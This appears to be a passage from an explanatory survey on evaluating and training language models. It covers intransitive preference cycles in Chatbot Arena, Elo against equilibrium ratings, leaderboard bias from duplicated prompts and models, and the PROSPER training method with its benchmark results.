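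Bakshi and colleagues found a clear failure of the Bradley–Terry model, in which votes between closely related models are more one-sided than their scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. For two versions of the same model, the true log-odds were about 1.37 times the predicted ones. This makes the stronger model's lead larger but doesn't change the order of the two models, so it isn't a cycle.

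Finding no cycles doesn't prove that there are none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the usual test, starting from the assumption that the results have no consistent order and checking whether the data rule this out. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. These results would most easily become a cycle if C were really at least as good as A. The test statistic is then 4.03, just short of the 4.23 needed for 95 per cent confidence. With 61 wins out of 100 in each pairing, it would be 4.88 and the test would confirm the order. The test requires the same number of votes for every pair, so it doesn't yet apply to Chatbot Arena, where some pairs never meet.

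Cycles are easier to find when the "voters" are different measures of quality. On the logic questions of one benchmark, *Beyond Arrow* let accuracy, speed and brevity each cast one vote:

- GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity.
- Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed.
- GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

*Beyond Arrow* found at least one such cycle in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. The 23 models can be grouped into threes in 1,771 ways, and a subject counts if even one group forms a cycle, so this result does not show that most groups do.

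### Repeated prompts and models

A score can also mislead when there are no cycles. Liu and colleagues, whose 2025 work on choosing an equilibrium came up earlier, simulated developers competing for a high Elo rating. Each model has a level of ability in several skills, and each prompt tests a mixture of those skills. A model's advantage over another on a prompt is the difference in their abilities, weighted by that mixture. Each model therefore has a single average strength on any fixed set of prompts, so cycles are impossible.

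In each round, the simulation added a new model, chosen to have the highest rating so far. Under Elo, the new models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most. If 60 per cent of the testing is on writing and 40 per cent on coding, a point of ability in writing raises the average by 0.6 and a point in coding by 0.4. The models specialised even more when the simulation also added prompts that best separated the existing models, because by then the models differed most in the skill they had specialised in.

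With equilibrium ratings, both the models and the prompts stayed varied. The equilibrium gives weight to prompts that separate the strongest models, so the skills it emphasized changed as the models improved.

Liu and colleagues then rated 17 real models on 500 prompts, using a game with three players. The "king" picks a model, the "rebel" picks a rival, and the third player picks a prompt and gains when one answer is clearly better than the other. A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching to it from the equilibrium strategy. At first, the ranking differed from Elo's by only one or two places for a few models. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini had fallen far down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500.

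Gemini 1.5 Pro's first place is less convincing than its stability, because it was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers. The method also needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt, which here took 544,000 judgments, whereas a prompt on Chatbot Arena normally gets one vote on one pair.

*Deviation Ratings* tested its method on LiveBench, a benchmark that scores every model on 18 tasks. Elo and plain averages produced almost the same ranking and separated the leading models. The deviation ratings put GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a four-way tie for first, because each did especially well on a particular task, such as writing code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. The tie shows that the best choice depends on the task, but it doesn't help someone who needs one model for everything.

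Adding copies of one model can also change the scores of others. Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 models. For each chosen model, they added ten copies of whichever other model helped it most. Most of the chosen models rose one to seven places, and one rose from 19th to 4th.

Copied models and copied prompts cause bias for different reasons. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly and there were plenty of votes, adding a copy of a model would change nothing, because a model's results against any opponent would imply the same strength. The jumps must come from departures from Bradley–Terry, including cycles, or from chance. Chance could account for much of the effect, because there are about 70 votes per pair on average and the copies repeat the original's votes exactly. Copied prompts cause bias even with perfect data, because they change how often one model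 beats another.

### The case for a single score

A single score per model works well when data are sparse. The 129 models in the largest test form 8,256 pairs, and only about a third had 50 or more decisive votes. Scores can predict the other pairs because each model's results against one opponent help predict its results against the rest. A method that estimates cycles has to estimate more parameters from the same votes. This is why plain Elo often beat multidimensional Elo on records of human games, and the Chatbot Arena results follow the same pattern.

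The order is also stable under the corrections researchers have tried. When Bakshi and colleagues allowed for related models, scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. A developer who needs the win rate between an old version and a new one can estimate it to within roughly 3 percentage points by collecting about 260 direct votes.

A leaderboard can also handle uneven prompts without a more complicated score, by publishing separate scores for coding, writing or each language. Users can then look at the one that matches their needs. In an equilibrium rating, the weights come from the equilibrium calculation and may not match those needs.

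A single score can't separate models that are almost equal. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing 3 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. They chose the most influential votes they could find, and random changes of similar size hardly affected the overall order. The top two models were practically tied, so it makes sense to publish margins of error with the score rather than abandon it.

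### Training on cyclic preferences

A leaderboard averages over thousands of prompts, which hides most cycles, but the cycles remain in training, which compares different answers to the same prompt. Developers usually first fit a reward model that gives each answer a numerical score, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

No reward model can represent a cycle, for the same reason that no set of strength values can. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when no two answers tie, rewards can represent the preferences if and only if there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the answers can be put in order and numbered. As in the earlier voting example, three people with different but consistent tastes are enough to produce a cycle.

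The alternative is to train a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer, to do as well as possible against its strongest rival. The best such policy is the equilibrium that Nash averaging uses, with answers in place of agents, so no rival can win more than half the comparisons on average.

This becomes harder when a judge scores answers on several criteria. The mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1956 that the order of moves can then matter. Suppose a thorough answer always wins on thoroughness and a brief one always wins on brevity. If the learner commits to using each answer half the time, an opponent can always give the thorough answer and choose thoroughness as the criterion. The learner then ties half the time and loses the other half, for a score of 25 per cent. If the opponent had to commit first, the learner could copy its answers and score 50 per cent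 on both criteria.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, propose a training method for this case, called PROSPER. It looks for a policy that does well on its worst criterion against a strong rival, but penalises the rival for moving too far from a fixed reference model. The penalty makes the best rival easy to calculate. The rival gives answer y with a probability proportional to

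π_ref(y) · e^(−P(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving y, P(y) is the learner's chance of beating y on the chosen criterion, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the learner beats one 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. With β = 0.2, the rival gives the harder answer 88 per cent of the time. There is no need to train a second model as the rival, because the method can reweight samples from the reference model.

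For each prompt, PROSPER

- generates answers from the learner and the reference model;
- has a judge compare them on every item of a checklist written for that prompt;
- finds the item on which the learner does worst against the reweighted reference answers;
- adjusts the learner towards answers that do better on that item.

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether their judge, Qwen3-14B, was cyclic. With enough answers to the same prompt, it often was. Judging each checklist item separately reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and compared PROSPER with RLCF, an existing method that combines the checklist scores into one reward. They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER:

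| Training method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall judgment | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER clearly beat RLCF, but handling cycles accounts for only part of the gain. The version with a fixed rival always compares the learner with the reference model, so each answer has a fixed win rate on each item and cycles play no role. It still achieved 5.2 of the 6.8 points that PROSPER gained on Arena-Hard, and 14.1 of the 18.3 points on AlpacaEval before the length correction. The stronger rival added the rest. On five tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the average score fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7.
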